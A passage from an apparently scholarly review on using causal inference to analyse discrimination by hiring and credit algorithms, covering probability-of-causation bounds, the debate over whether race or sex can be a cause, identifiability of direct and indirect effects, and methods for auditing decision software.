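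| Applicants who would lose a place | Rejected applicants who would gain one | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 15 | 16.7% |

Without the assumption that the change can only help, the probability therefore lies anywhere from 5.6% to 16.7%. Writing p<sub>0</sub> for the 10% and p<sub>1</sub> for the 15%, the limits are

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} \;\leq\; P(Y_{x_1,W=0}=1 \mid X=0, W=0, Z=0, Y=0) \;\leq\; \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0}$$

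(The upper limit has this form when p<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1 − p<sub>0</sub>.) Data on more applicants would not narrow the range. Nobody observes the same person treated as a member of both groups, so the two shortlisting rates are not enough to determine how many people would have lost their places.

A civil court normally decides whether something is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%. Even the upper limit is only a third of that. She could pass 50% without relying on the assumption only if the software shortlisted more than 55% of people like her when it treated them as group A. If each of the 90 sued separately and had to prove from these figures that the bonus would have changed the result, all 90 would lose, although at least 5 of them missed a place because of the bonus.

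She does not have to prove that much to establish discrimination, because the bonus openly favours group A. The probability matters more for what she can recover. On these figures, there is at least an 83% chance that the software would have rejected her anyway, so an American employer sued under the motivating-factor provision could probably limit the remedy. A British tribunal can reduce compensation for lost earnings to reflect the chance that she would not have got the job.

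Evidence about her own score could give a definite answer instead of the percentages. If the employer kept her application and the software gives the same result every time, an expert can rerun the software on her application with the bonus and see whether she reaches the shortlist.

### A decision-theoretic model of British law

Sargeant and Magnusson approach legal causation through the employer's decision and do not try to draw a graph of society. In their model, the employer predicts how each applicant would perform and then chooses the decision with the highest expected value to itself. In the notation used here, with P̂ for the software's estimate and u for the value the employer places on a decision y when the outcome is t, the choice is

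$$Y = \arg\max_y \sum_t u(t,y)\,\hat{P}(T=t \mid \text{features})$$

A protected characteristic can affect this choice through u or P̂. It affects u if the employer accepts a 50% chance of good performance from group A but demands 60% from group B, which economists call taste-based discrimination. It affects P̂ if the employer uses the same cut-off for everybody but predicts worse performance for group B, which corresponds to statistical discrimination.

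A difference in predictions may reflect a real difference or a mistake, and Sargeant and Magnusson think the law should treat these differently. They define the error for applicant i as the estimated probability minus the true one:

$$\epsilon_i = \hat{\pi}_i - \pi_i$$

Conditional estimation parity means that the average error does not depend on the protected characteristic among people with the same legitimate features, written L:

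$$E[\epsilon \mid X, L] = E[\epsilon \mid L]$$

The developer's target is to make the difference between the two sides as small as possible. Three imaginary sets of predictions show how this differs from requiring equal predictions. All the applicants have the same legitimate features:

| True chance of good performance (A, B) | Predicted chance (A, B) | Average error in points (A, B) | Equal predictions? | Estimation parity? |
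|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 60%, 50% | 0, −10 | no | no |
| 60%, 50% | 60%, 50% | 0, 0 | no | yes |
| 60%, 50% | 55%, 55% | −5, +5 | yes | no |

If the groups really have the same chance, as in the top row, the target amounts to conditional parity in the predictions. If they don't, forcing equal predictions introduces an error.

Estimation parity cannot settle whether discrimination is direct. The software in the middle row might predict accurately by using each applicant's ethnic group, and its accuracy would not excuse that. Sargeant and Magnusson accept this, and cite the 2011 European ruling that stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums. Estimation parity is more useful for indirect discrimination, where an employer has to justify its software and an avoidable error against one group would weaken its case.

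They apply the model to a decision of Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A man had asked for credit to pay for online purchases. The bank's scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same gender, first language, age and place of residence. The system did not collect information about his income or finances, and the bank refused him. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, so he could show but-for causation in his own case without an estimate of probability.

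The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim, but held that the bank should have assessed the man's own income, debts and credit history. The bank had no evidence that living in a particular area showed whether an individual could repay. Age might be relevant for young people with little credit history, but that did not justify this system. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine.

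Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that nobody observes the true probabilities, which is the main weakness of their target. In the Finnish case, they rely instead on the tribunal's legal conclusions. The system scored Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers with the same legitimate features. The tribunal saw no legitimate reason for a difference in creditworthiness, and Sargeant and Magnusson infer that the lower scores were estimation errors. The inference may be right, but the tribunal had not measured how often each group repaid.

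It is less convincing for gender. They say that gender should not be part of the true process because the law prohibits its use, but a prohibition does not change how often men and women repay their debts. If women do repay more often, a score that uses gender may be accurate and still unlawful. The bank would then be directly discriminating even if its estimation error were zero.

Average errors are easier to estimate than individual ones. Among people with the same legitimate features, a lender could compare each group's average predicted probability of repayment with the proportion who repaid. But the comparison would leave out applicants the lender refused, like the man in Finland, because it can't observe whether they would have repaid.

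## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

To find the effect of ethnic group on a decision, an analyst changes the variable for ethnic group, X, in a causal model and works out what follows. Statisticians have objected that nobody can change a person's race or sex, so neither can be a cause. Social constructionists object that the change makes no sense even as a hypothetical, because much of what a causal graph shows as an effect of race is part of what race is. The statisticians' objection has fairly good answers, but the constructionists' objection is harder to answer and threatens the distinction between direct and indirect effects.

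### The manipulability objection

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that a cause must be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, apply to a person or withhold. He and his colleague Donald Rubin had a slogan for this, "no causation without manipulation". Holland excluded race because an attribute can change only if its bearer changes too and is "no longer the same unit" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann, 2019, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*).

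Timing is a related difficulty. If a person acquires a race at birth, almost everything else about her comes later and may be an effect of it. An analyst who holds education fixed may therefore remove part of the effect of race.

The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused whether an effect exists with how difficult it is to measure. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, makes a similar point about smoking. No ethics board would let researchers force people to smoke, but everyone knows what the experiment would look like. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that two of the objection's premises are false and that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

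Even a possible way of manipulating race may be the wrong one for testing discrimination. Marcellesi imagined altering a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Weinberger points out that this would not help a rejected job applicant show discrimination, since a lifetime as a member of another race might have led her to a different career, and she might never have applied.

### The constructionist objection

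Kohler-Hausmann, a lawyer and sociologist, accepts that researchers can get round the practical problem. Her paper's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Her objection is about what such an experiment changes.

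In the constructionist view, race is a social position, and slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal schooling turned certain physical features into signs of that position. To isolate the effect of "race alone", a researcher would have to remove the schooling, the neighbourhoods and the associations, leaving only skin colour or a name. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay while holding history, language and institutions fixed.

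She also doubts that two applicants can be alike in everything except race. Suppose a researcher gives a black and a white applicant the same high school diploma in a city with segregated schools. An employer may assume that the black applicant's school was worse. If the researcher names a well-known, mostly white school for both, the employer may make other assumptions about how the black applicant got there. No version is neutral, and choosing one requires knowledge of how race works in that city.

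In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the objection at modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which an analyst can alter without changing the others. The assumption works for causes, such as a stone that breaks a window, but fails for what philosophers call constitutive relations, in which one thing is part of what makes another what it is. August, for example, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere, not a cause of it.

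Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and acceptance of the pope's authority. Under modularity, an analyst could suppose that all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays and that being Catholic still had its other effects. But Catholicism consists partly of these practices, so changing them for everyone would change the religion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the Berkeley graph is wrong about sex for the same reason. People associate mathematics with men, and this association is part of what being a man or a woman means socially. An analyst who equalises men's and women's applications to the mathematics department is therefore imagining a society in which sex has a different meaning.

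They then ask why a direct effect of sex is objectionable. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is acting unfairly, but this isn't discrimination in the legally relevant sense, because earlobes have no wider social significance. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. Similarly, the direct effect of sex on admission matters because of the other arrows in the causal diagram, which the analyst blocks to measure that effect.

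Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it, as "cowardly" does. Applying the concept requires an account of what the social category consists of and a moral view of how people in that category should be treated, and measuring a difference in outcomes does not provide either.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) ask which theory of race would make counterfactual fairness coherent. If races do not exist, as sceptics hold, a counterfactual has no race to change. If race is a social construct, they doubt that an analyst can vary it separately from the injustice that gives it its meaning. They reject the remaining theory, that race is a biological trait, as outdated and harmful.

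Part of their criticism does not apply to counterfactual fairness. They describe it as changing a person's race while everything else about her stays the same, but the definition lets everything that depends on race change too. The criticism applies better to direct effects, for which the analyst does hold experience fixed. As *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes, it also applies to the test in *Carson v Bethlehem Steel*, which keeps "everything else" the same. Counterfactual fairness still requires a trait such as race to be separate from the features that change with it, which constructionists deny.

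### What happens to direct and indirect effects

How the 19-point gap in the hiring example divides depends on what the modeller counts as part of ethnic group:

| Counted as part of X | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| the entry on the form | 5 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| the entry and experience | 15 points | 0 | 4 points |
| the entry, experience and region | 19 points | 0 | 0 |

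The software and the applicants are the same in every row. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would not endorse any row, because they reject this way of dividing the gap. They say that acting on a feature that partly constitutes sex is not always wrongful, and that when it is, the reasons are moral. They would replace causal graphs with "constitutive diagrams" showing which social facts make a category what it is, but they don't explain how to calculate anything from one.

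The legal distinction depends less than the mathematical one on defining race or sex. A British court can tell the bonus from the experience rule by looking at the criterion the employer applied, without deciding what ethnicity is. But when a claimant says that a criterion is inextricably linked to her characteristic, the court must decide how much belongs to the characteristic itself. Direct discrimination law also protects people whose group has not been subordinated. Peter James won his case about the swimming pool without having to show that men had a history of disadvantage.

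Kohler-Hausmann has a stronger argument when she says that a counterfactual cannot settle whether treatment is wrongful. In the litigation over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a chance of more than 36% if Harvard treated him as white, and more than 95% if it treated him as African American. In 2003 the Supreme Court had allowed universities to consider race, and in 2023 it ruled against Harvard. Even if the expert's figures were exactly right, a court could not have determined from them which of those positions to take.

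Her objection is weaker when the question concerns a single decision. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic may reject the pope's authority without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, a group A applicant may have little experience, and an employer may already have applications from several such people. Comparing one of them with a similar applicant from group B does not require imagining a different society. But the indirect effect depends on estimating what would happen if everyone in group B had group A's experience, which does require imagining one.

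### Studying the decision-maker's perception

In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the person who makes a decision instead of the person it affects. The treatment is then the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race, which a researcher can vary by changing a name or photograph. This also solves the timing problem, because anything that was true of the applicant before the decision-maker perceived her race cannot be an effect of that perception.

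In a case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, the government's expert analysed 20,059 forms that sheriff's deputies had filled in. In 2015 the judge rejected the expert's evidence of discrimination against Hispanic drivers, partly because he had not compared drivers who behaved similarly after being stopped. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, that comparison could hide discrimination, because the deputies had already seen the drivers by then. Their perception of a driver's ethnicity could have affected both how the driver behaved and what the deputies wrote down.

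Using perceived race in place of race preserves much of what a direct claim needs, since the question there is how the employer would have treated a similar person whom it perceived differently. But it leaves out earlier events. Weinberger observes that the current employer's perception does not explain why an applicant lacks qualifications, so perceived race cannot replace race on the causal path that runs through experience. Greiner and Rubin accept that their method depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". That suits direct discrimination, but in an indirect claim an employer must justify its rule even if other people caused the disadvantage.

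Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving race involves more than one thing. They cite experiments in which names common among black Americans led people to form beliefs about income and criminal records. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who wants to measure the full effect of that perception should let them vary, but many researchers try to hold them constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this amounts to an unstated moral judgement about which reactions to race count as discrimination.

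A study's design can affect whether it finds an effect of race. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant because her name makes him suspect a criminal record. If researchers stated on every CV that the applicant had no record, they would remove that suspicion and might find no effect. A court would still have good reason to call the original rejection direct discrimination, because the manager would not have suspected a white applicant with the same CV.

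### Splitting race into components

In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", or a collection of traits. Some traits, such as skin colour, are hard to change, while others, such as dialect, neighbourhood or name, are easier. A researcher measures the effect of the trait that matters for the question.

Treating race as a bundle of components helps more with indirect discrimination than perceived race does, because employers' rules often use one of the components. A study of neighbourhood could show how much a region rule harms group B. But it would measure the effect of neighbourhood, and someone would still have to explain why that counts as an effect of race. Weinberger complains that the proposal does not explain how the components relate to the bundle. Kohler-Hausmann objects that removing one component may change the effects of the others. For instance,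 living in a poor neighbourhood may affect how an employer reads a black applicant's dialect.

### Weinberger's defence of causal analysis

For Weinberger, a name on a CV is a signal of race and not a part of it. A researcher changes the signal to what it would have been if the applicant had belonged to another group:

$$X \text{ (race)} \rightarrow S \text{ (signal)} \rightarrow Y \text{ (decision)}$$

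An ordinary intervention would cut S off from X and set S to any value. Here the new value has to carry information about race, so researchers who send out fictitious CVs first check that employers associate the names with a group.

He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The high price of an original is a social fact, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test the effect on its price. But a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, and so learn about authenticity by changing only the label. A category can therefore be socially constructed without being identical to the signs people use to recognise it.

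Weinberger uses this to answer an example from Kohler-Hausmann. In her imaginary society, commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. She thinks an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes would miss the point. Weinberger agrees that such an experiment would not explain why Royals have their status. It also would not settle whether the treatment is wrong, so it would be of limited use to a lawmaker deciding whether to forbid it. But he argues that giving a commoner a cape and a stick would show whether people treat Royals differently on pavements, which is vital for anyone unsure whether they do. He adds that without such a test, the law could not distinguish rejection because of race from rejection because of simple dislike.

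His account fits badly with cases in which an employer mistakes an applicant's race. He accepts that an employer who rejects a white applicant, wrongly believing him to be black, has not discriminated against him by race. British law covers such cases, and they are easier to explain if the cause is perceived race.

Weinberger also concedes that his method works only if the signals are few and separable. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man copying Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copying Donald Trump's. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. But people judge a man's smile differently from a woman's, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Once every gesture needs adjusting, it is no longer clear what the experiment holds fixed. Weinberger also doesn't resolve how to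 treat redlining or how to separate race from class. His defence therefore covers many claims of direct discrimination but barely covers neutral rules.

### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, try to build the constructionist criticism into a statistical test. Ordinary situation testing is a statistical version of the courts' comparator. An analyst finds equal numbers of people similar to a rejected applicant from her own group and from the other group. If the software rejected noticeably more of the similar people from her own group, she may have a case.

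In an example from Alvarez and Ruggieri, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The ordinary test for discrimination would compare women and men with roughly those figures. Alvarez and Ruggieri keep the group of women but change the group of men. They use a structural causal model to estimate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and they select men with figures close to these. They call the principle "fairness given the difference", a phrase taken from Kohler-Hausmann.

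One of the two tests can find a difference where the other finds none. Suppose the hiring software has no bonus and gives one point per year of experience. The ordinary test compares a group B applicant who has five years of experience with group A applicants who also have five, and they all get the same score. If members of group A have three more years on average, the new test compares her with people who have eight years and score three points higher.

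In experiments on synthetic and real data, the new test flagged more cases than the ordinary one. It also flagged some where the software satisfied counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with one imagined version of that person. A borderline applicant may get the same decision in both versions even though the software treats people similar to the real applicant differently from people similar to the imagined one.

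Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the test for indirect discrimination in EU law. It would be of little use in a British direct claim, where the comparator's circumstances must not differ materially from the claimant's. In indirect claims, it is useful because it shows a disadvantage that a comparison with identical people would hide. But any bank that lends according to income would probably fail the test, even though it may be able to justify using income. The test also assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables, whereas family history in the hiring example affected both ethnic group and region. If the analyst ignored this, the imagined applicant from group A would live in the same place as the real one from group B, and the test would not detect the effect of the region rule.

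It also does not fully answer Kohler-Hausmann, because although the comparators are no longer identical, the model still has a separate variable for sex with arrows to salary and savings. Phenomenal World (2019) makes a similar point about path-specific methods, in which the analyst still switches race between black and white at the top of a graph.

### Editing an algorithm's input

An auditor can test whether a program's decision depends on the ethnic group recorded on an application by changing that entry, running the same program again and comparing the results. The objection that race cannot be a cause because it cannot be manipulated is largely irrelevant to this test, because the auditor changes only the application.

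Editing the input also avoids part of the constructionist objection if the program is a simple formula. A manager who learns an applicant's ethnic group may read the rest of her CV differently, but a formula that adds a fixed bonus for group A still counts her experience in the same way. Weerts and colleagues note that in a linear model the coefficient on a feature shows how strongly the model uses it, while for more complex models an auditor has to change the inputs and observe the output.

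A language model that reads whole CVs is more like the manager. Changing a name may alter how it interprets a school, an address or a gap in employment. The auditor then has to decide which of those details to change along with the name, and so faces Weinberger's problem of open-ended signals again.

Editing an applicant's recorded ethnic group does not change the applicant's experience, and it will reveal no effect in software that never receives ethnic group, even if the software relies on a proxy for it. When the edit does reveal an effect, that does not show the effect is wrongful. For example, a medical program that recommends prostate screening should respond when an auditor changes a patient's recorded sex.

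For indirect discrimination, the auditor can change the rule instead of the applicant. They can run the hiring software on the same applicants without region, or with a threshold of three years' experience instead of five, to measure how much each rule contributes to the gap. Nobody's ethnic group changes, so neither objection applies. The result only estimates the effect of changing the employer's policy, because people outside the capital might then start to apply.

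## Whether the effects can be worked out from data

The 5, 10 and 4 points in the hiring example come from equations that an auditor would rarely have. An auditor usually starts with a table of past applicants, with columns for ethnic group, region, experience and decision. Working out the effects from this table requires assumptions about how the data arose, and the experts in a discrimination case may disagree about those assumptions.

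### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what an observer sees, such as how often the software shortlists members of group B. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if the employer changed something, such as the region rule. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened to people the software has already rejected. Observational data alone are not enough to answer questions of intervention. Even an experiment cannot answer a counterfactual question about the past, because nobody can rerun it on the same people under the other condition.

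Suppose that half of the applicants in each of two ethnic groups, A and B, use a certain phrase in their CVs, and that nobody has recorded which ones. One program shortlists everyone who uses the phrase. Another shortlists members of group A who use it and members of group B who don't. Both programs shortlist 50% of each group, and would still do so if an experimenter changed the ethnic group on the forms at random. But changing the ethnic group on an applicant's form would reverse the result for every applicant under the second program and for none under the first.

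Bareinboim and three co-authors proved in 2022 that this kind of ambiguity is normal, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates the theorem as saying that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data alone do not determine the answers to interventional or counterfactual questions. An auditor who adds assumptions may still get an answer.

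### What the standard fairness model assumes

A causal quantity is identifiable if every model that fits both the assumptions and the data gives the same value for it. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that the assumptions of the standard fairness model make the average direct, indirect and spurious effects identifiable. For group B, the direct effect is

$$DE_{x_0,x_1}(x_0) = \sum_{z,w} P(z,w \mid x_0)\,[P(Y=1 \mid x_1,z,w) - P(Y=1 \mid x_0,z,w)]$$

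Everything on the right-hand side is a frequency that the auditor can compute from the table. The auditor compares the two groups' shortlisting rates among applicants with the same region and experience, then averages the differences according to how common each combination is in group B:

| Region and experience | Share of group B | Group B shortlisted | Group A shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| elsewhere, under five years | 42% | 10% | 15% |
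| capital, under five years | 28% | 30% | 35% |
| elsewhere, five years or more | 18% | 50% | 55% |
| capital, five years or more | 12% | 70% | 75% |

The difference is 5 points in every row, so the direct effect is 5 points. The other two effects have similar formulas:

$$IE_{x_1,x_0}(x_0) = \sum_{z,w} P(Y=1 \mid x_1,z,w)\,[P(w \mid x_0,z) - P(w \mid x_1,z)]\, P(z \mid x_0)$$

$$SE_{x_1,x_0} = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid x_1,z)\,[P(z \mid x_0) - P(z \mid x_1)]$$

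These give −10 and −4 points, as before. The comparisons also require some overlap between the groups. If nobody in group A lived outside the capital, the auditor would have no group A rate to compare with group B's rate there.

Besides the arrow from ethnic group to region, the graph leaves out every dashed line except the one between those two variables. Each missing line asserts that no unrecorded factor affects both of the variables it would connect. The table gives an example of a hidden factor for each missing line, and the effects that the auditor could no longer compute if it existed:

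| Missing line | Example of a hidden factor | Effects lost |
|---|---|---|
| experience and shortlisting | an illness that interrupts a career and leaves gaps in the CV that the software penalises | direct and indirect |
| region and shortlisting | family wealth that pays for a home in the capital and a course that the software rewards | all three |
| region and experience | family contacts that bring people to the capital and into the trade | all three |
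| ethnic group and experience | a grandparent's migration that shaped both a person's ethnic group and the family trade | all three |
| ethnic group and shortlisting | a family history that shaped both a person's ethnic group and a language skill that the software rewards | all three |

Plečko and Bareinboim found that an auditor can sometimes recover the effects by replacing a broad category such as "mediators" with a detailed graph of the variables inside it. This does not work when a hidden factor links ethnic group directly to shortlisting.

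### Missing and extra columns

If the table has no column for experience, the auditor can compare only applicants from the same region. In the capital, the software shortlists 57% of group A and 42% of group B, and elsewhere it shortlists 37% and 22%. The difference is 15 points in both places, so the formula gives a direct effect of 15 points. The 10 points from experience have joined the 5 from the bonus. Leaving out region has a similar result:

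| Columns in the data besides ethnic group and decision | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| experience and region | 5 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| region | 15 points | 0 | 4 points |
| experience | 9 points | 10 points | 0 |
| neither | 19 points | 0 | 0 |

If the data did not include experience, there would appear to be a direct effect of 10 points even at an employer that gave no bonus. The choice of variables can therefore make indirect discrimination look like direct discrimination, and so appear to deprive the employer of a defence it is entitled to use. In Britain, such a figure might help a claimant shift the burden of proof to the employer, which would then have good reason to produce the missing records.

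The estimates can also be wrong when the data record a mediator too coarsely. In a simulation in *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021), the true direct effect was 1 and the total effect was 17. When the analyst recorded the mediator in four equal-sized bands instead of exactly, the estimated direct effect was 13, because most of the indirect effect was counted as direct.

Adding columns can cause the opposite error. If the employer's expert includes each applicant's final score, which already contains the bonus, the direct effect disappears from the estimate because applicants with the same score get the same decision. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to deal with both errors. An analyst would use all the recorded features to estimate how well each applicant would do the job, then compare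 the groups while controlling only for that estimate. The analyst would also test how far an unrecorded factor could change the result. The method measures unjustified disparity rather than a direct effect, and it needs a trustworthy record of job performance, which ratings from biased managers would not provide.

### Hidden confounders and selection

The unrecorded preparation that Kruskal suspected at Berkeley would be a hidden factor affecting both the mediator and the decision. Some such factors are effects of the protected characteristic. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) gives the example of discrimination that affects both education and cardiovascular health. In hiring, earlier discrimination might have shortened the careers of group B and left its members with weaker references, which the software reads. The paper gives formulas for the error such a factor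 causes, and they hold whatever the shape of the relationships between the variables, but an analyst still has to judge how strong the factor might be.

Selection into the dataset can also hide a direct effect. Suppose that half of each group has good references, and a recruitment agency forwards every applicant from group A but only those from group B with good references. The employer gives everyone in group A a chance of an interview 10 points higher than that of someone from group B with similar references. It interviews 70% of group A's applicants with good references and 50% of the rest, which averages 60%. It also interviews 60% of the applicants it sees from group B, so the bonus can be detected only if the data include references.

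*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) tests a similar problem with simulated arrests and criminal charges. Police officers may discriminate when they arrest people, and prosecutors then decide whom to charge. Estimates of discrimination in charging were accurate when the data included race, criminal history and the officer's report, which were the only direct influences on the prosecutor. This held even with an unknown amount of discrimination in the arrests, but the estimates were wrong when the report was missing. The estimates also cover only the charging decision. In the same way, evidence that an employer treats forwarded applicants equally would not show that the agency forwarded them without discriminating.

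### Disagreement about the graph

Experts can also disagree about which arrows to draw, even when they use the same data. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) drew a graph for the COMPAS data with help from an algorithm. The algorithm uses patterns of association to rule out certain arrows, and it allows for hidden common causes. Several graphs usually remain possible, so Rho and colleagues narrowed them down with background knowledge, for example that a criminal record cannot change a person's age.

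Rho and colleagues' final graph has no causal path from race to the risk score. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero by assumption, and the whole racial gap is spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for data from the same source allows both a direct path and one through prior offences, although Bareinboim co-wrote both papers. Part of the disagreement may arise because the papers group races differently and Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values. A court would have to estimate the size of the direct effect if it accepted Plečko and Bareinboim's graph, but not if it accepted the graph without a path.

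### Ranges instead of single values

An analyst who cannot identify an effect can still look for the range of values that fit the data, which is called partial identification. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) replaces the assumption that there are no hidden confounders with a limit on their strength, written Γ. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Suppose half of the applicants in a region belong to group A. If Γ is 2, a hidden factor can be between two thirds and four thirds as common among the actual members of group A as it would be if an experimenter assigned people to that group.

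Schröder and colleagues trained neural networks on synthetic data with a hidden confounder. For a network trained only for accuracy, the direct effect was between 0.06 and 0.14, the indirect effect between −0.25 and −0.14, and the spurious effect between −0.02 and 0.01. The range for the direct effect excludes zero, so hidden confounding within the chosen limit, Γ, could not account for all of that effect. But experts cannot determine the right value of Γ from the data, and an opposing expert could choose a larger one and get a wider range.

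Rho and colleagues set no such limit and instead sample many possible hidden factors and equations that could have produced the data, then report the range that contains 95% of the results. On the COMPAS data, the range for the spurious effect of race was only about 4 percentage points wide. The ranges for age were much wider. If COMPAS had treated defendants over 30 as if they were younger, the share with a high score would have risen by 3 to 45 points. The spurious effect of age was between −26 and 32 points, so its direction was unclear.

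They also estimated the effect used in counterfactual fairness. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. Each range leaves out 5% of the sampled results, so its ends are not worst-case limits. The ranges also depend on how the method chooses its possible hidden factors, and more data would not necessarily remove that dependence.

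The average effect of a change may also not be enough to work out how many people it would harm. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, give an example of a medical treatment where the direct path harms half of the patients and the indirect path undoes that harm, while the reverse happens to the other half. Each path therefore harms half of the patients, although the treatment changes nobody's final outcome. Even a randomised trial gives only a range for the proportion harmed through each path, as the two shortlisting rates did for the rejected applicant earlier.

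If the hiring software starts to treat members of group B as if they belonged to group A, group B's shortlisting rate rises from 30% to 35%. These two rates are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 30% of group B losing places they now have, while others gain them. Yan and colleagues narrow such ranges by calculating one for each set of people with the same recorded background and then averaging the results. Doing this for each combination of region and experience lowers the upper limit from 30% to about 24%.

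### Inferring an AI system's model from its behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can learn about fairness in an AI system's internal model of the world by watching its decisions and their results. They make several assumptions:

- The system behaves as if it used a structural causal model to choose the decision with the highest expected utility.
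- In the environment where the observer watches it, that model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions.
- The observer can see the utility, which lies between 0 and 1.
- The protected characteristic has two values.

Let R be the utility and c the rest of an applicant's record, here region and experience. The counterfactual fairness gap for a decision is the change in R that the system's model predicts if an applicant from group B with record c had belonged to group A. Bellot and colleagues proved that behaviour restricts this gap only to

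$$-E[R \mid x_0,c] \;\leq\; \text{gap} \;\leq\; 1 - E[R \mid x_0,c]$$

where E is the average when the system makes that decision. The range is always 1 wide and always includes zero. It follows simply from the fact that the unseen utility must lie between 0 and 1, so watching the system reveals nothing about it.

The direct discrimination gap is the difference in expected utility between the two groups when the model holds the record at c. Here behaviour does provide some information:

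$$\begin{aligned} \text{gap} &\geq E[R \mid x_1,c]P(x_1,c) - E[R \mid x_0,c]P(x_0,c) + P(x_0,c) - 1 \\ \text{gap} &\leq E[R \mid x_1,c]P(x_1,c) - E[R \mid x_0,c]P(x_0,c) + 1 - P(x_1,c) \end{aligned}$$

Without observations, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The observations reduce the width of this range from 2 to 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the share of applicants with that record. If the groups in the hiring example are the same size, 22.5% of applicants live in the capital and have at least five years' experience. If shortlisting these applicants brings an average utility of 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B, the direct gap lies between −0.85 and 0.925, and the counterfactual fairness gap lies between −0.7 and 0.3.

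The direct gap can therefore be bounded in a way that the counterfactual gap cannot, but the bounds are of little practical use. Their range is always at least 1 wide and always includes zero, so an observer could neither prove nor rule out direct discrimination in this sense. Both gaps also concern the system's expected utility rather than its decisions, whereas a British court would ask which criterion the system applied.

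### Auditing software and explaining past decisions

An auditor who can change the software's inputs is in a much stronger position than someone who only watches it. If f(x, z, w) is the software's chance of shortlisting an applicant, and group B has n<sub>0</sub> applicants, the direct effect is

$$DE_{x_0,x_1}(x_0) = \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{i:\,X_i=0} [f(1,z_i,w_i) - f(0,z_i,w_i)]$$

This is the average effect of editing the recorded ethnic group on each application from group B. Hidden confounders do not affect this calculation if the auditor has all the software's inputs. In the hiring example, the auditor would find a direct effect of 5 points and could subtract it from the 19-point gap to get 14 points for the indirect and spurious effects combined.

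Dividing the 14 points into 10 indirect and 4 spurious still requires assumptions about why the groups differ in experience and region. Schröder and colleagues use the same distinction when they train a model. They know how the model responds to its inputs, so they only need to allow for uncertainty about how the characteristic affects the mediators. After *Essop*, a claimant in an indirect discrimination case may not need to divide the points this way.

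Past human decisions are harder to analyse because nobody can rerun a manager's judgement with one fact changed. The analyst needs a record of everything that influenced the manager, including impressions from interviews that the manager may not have written down. An audit of software trained on those decisions can establish how the software treats group B, but not whether the managers discriminated.

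People without access to the software face much the same difficulty as analysts of human decisions. Rho and colleagues had COMPAS scores but could not run the program, and the claimants in *Mobley v Workday* did not get the company's bias-testing data. A claimant may need a court to let her expert run the software before she can present a definite figure for the direct effect, rather than a range that depends on disputed assumptions.

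## What causal audits of decision systems have found

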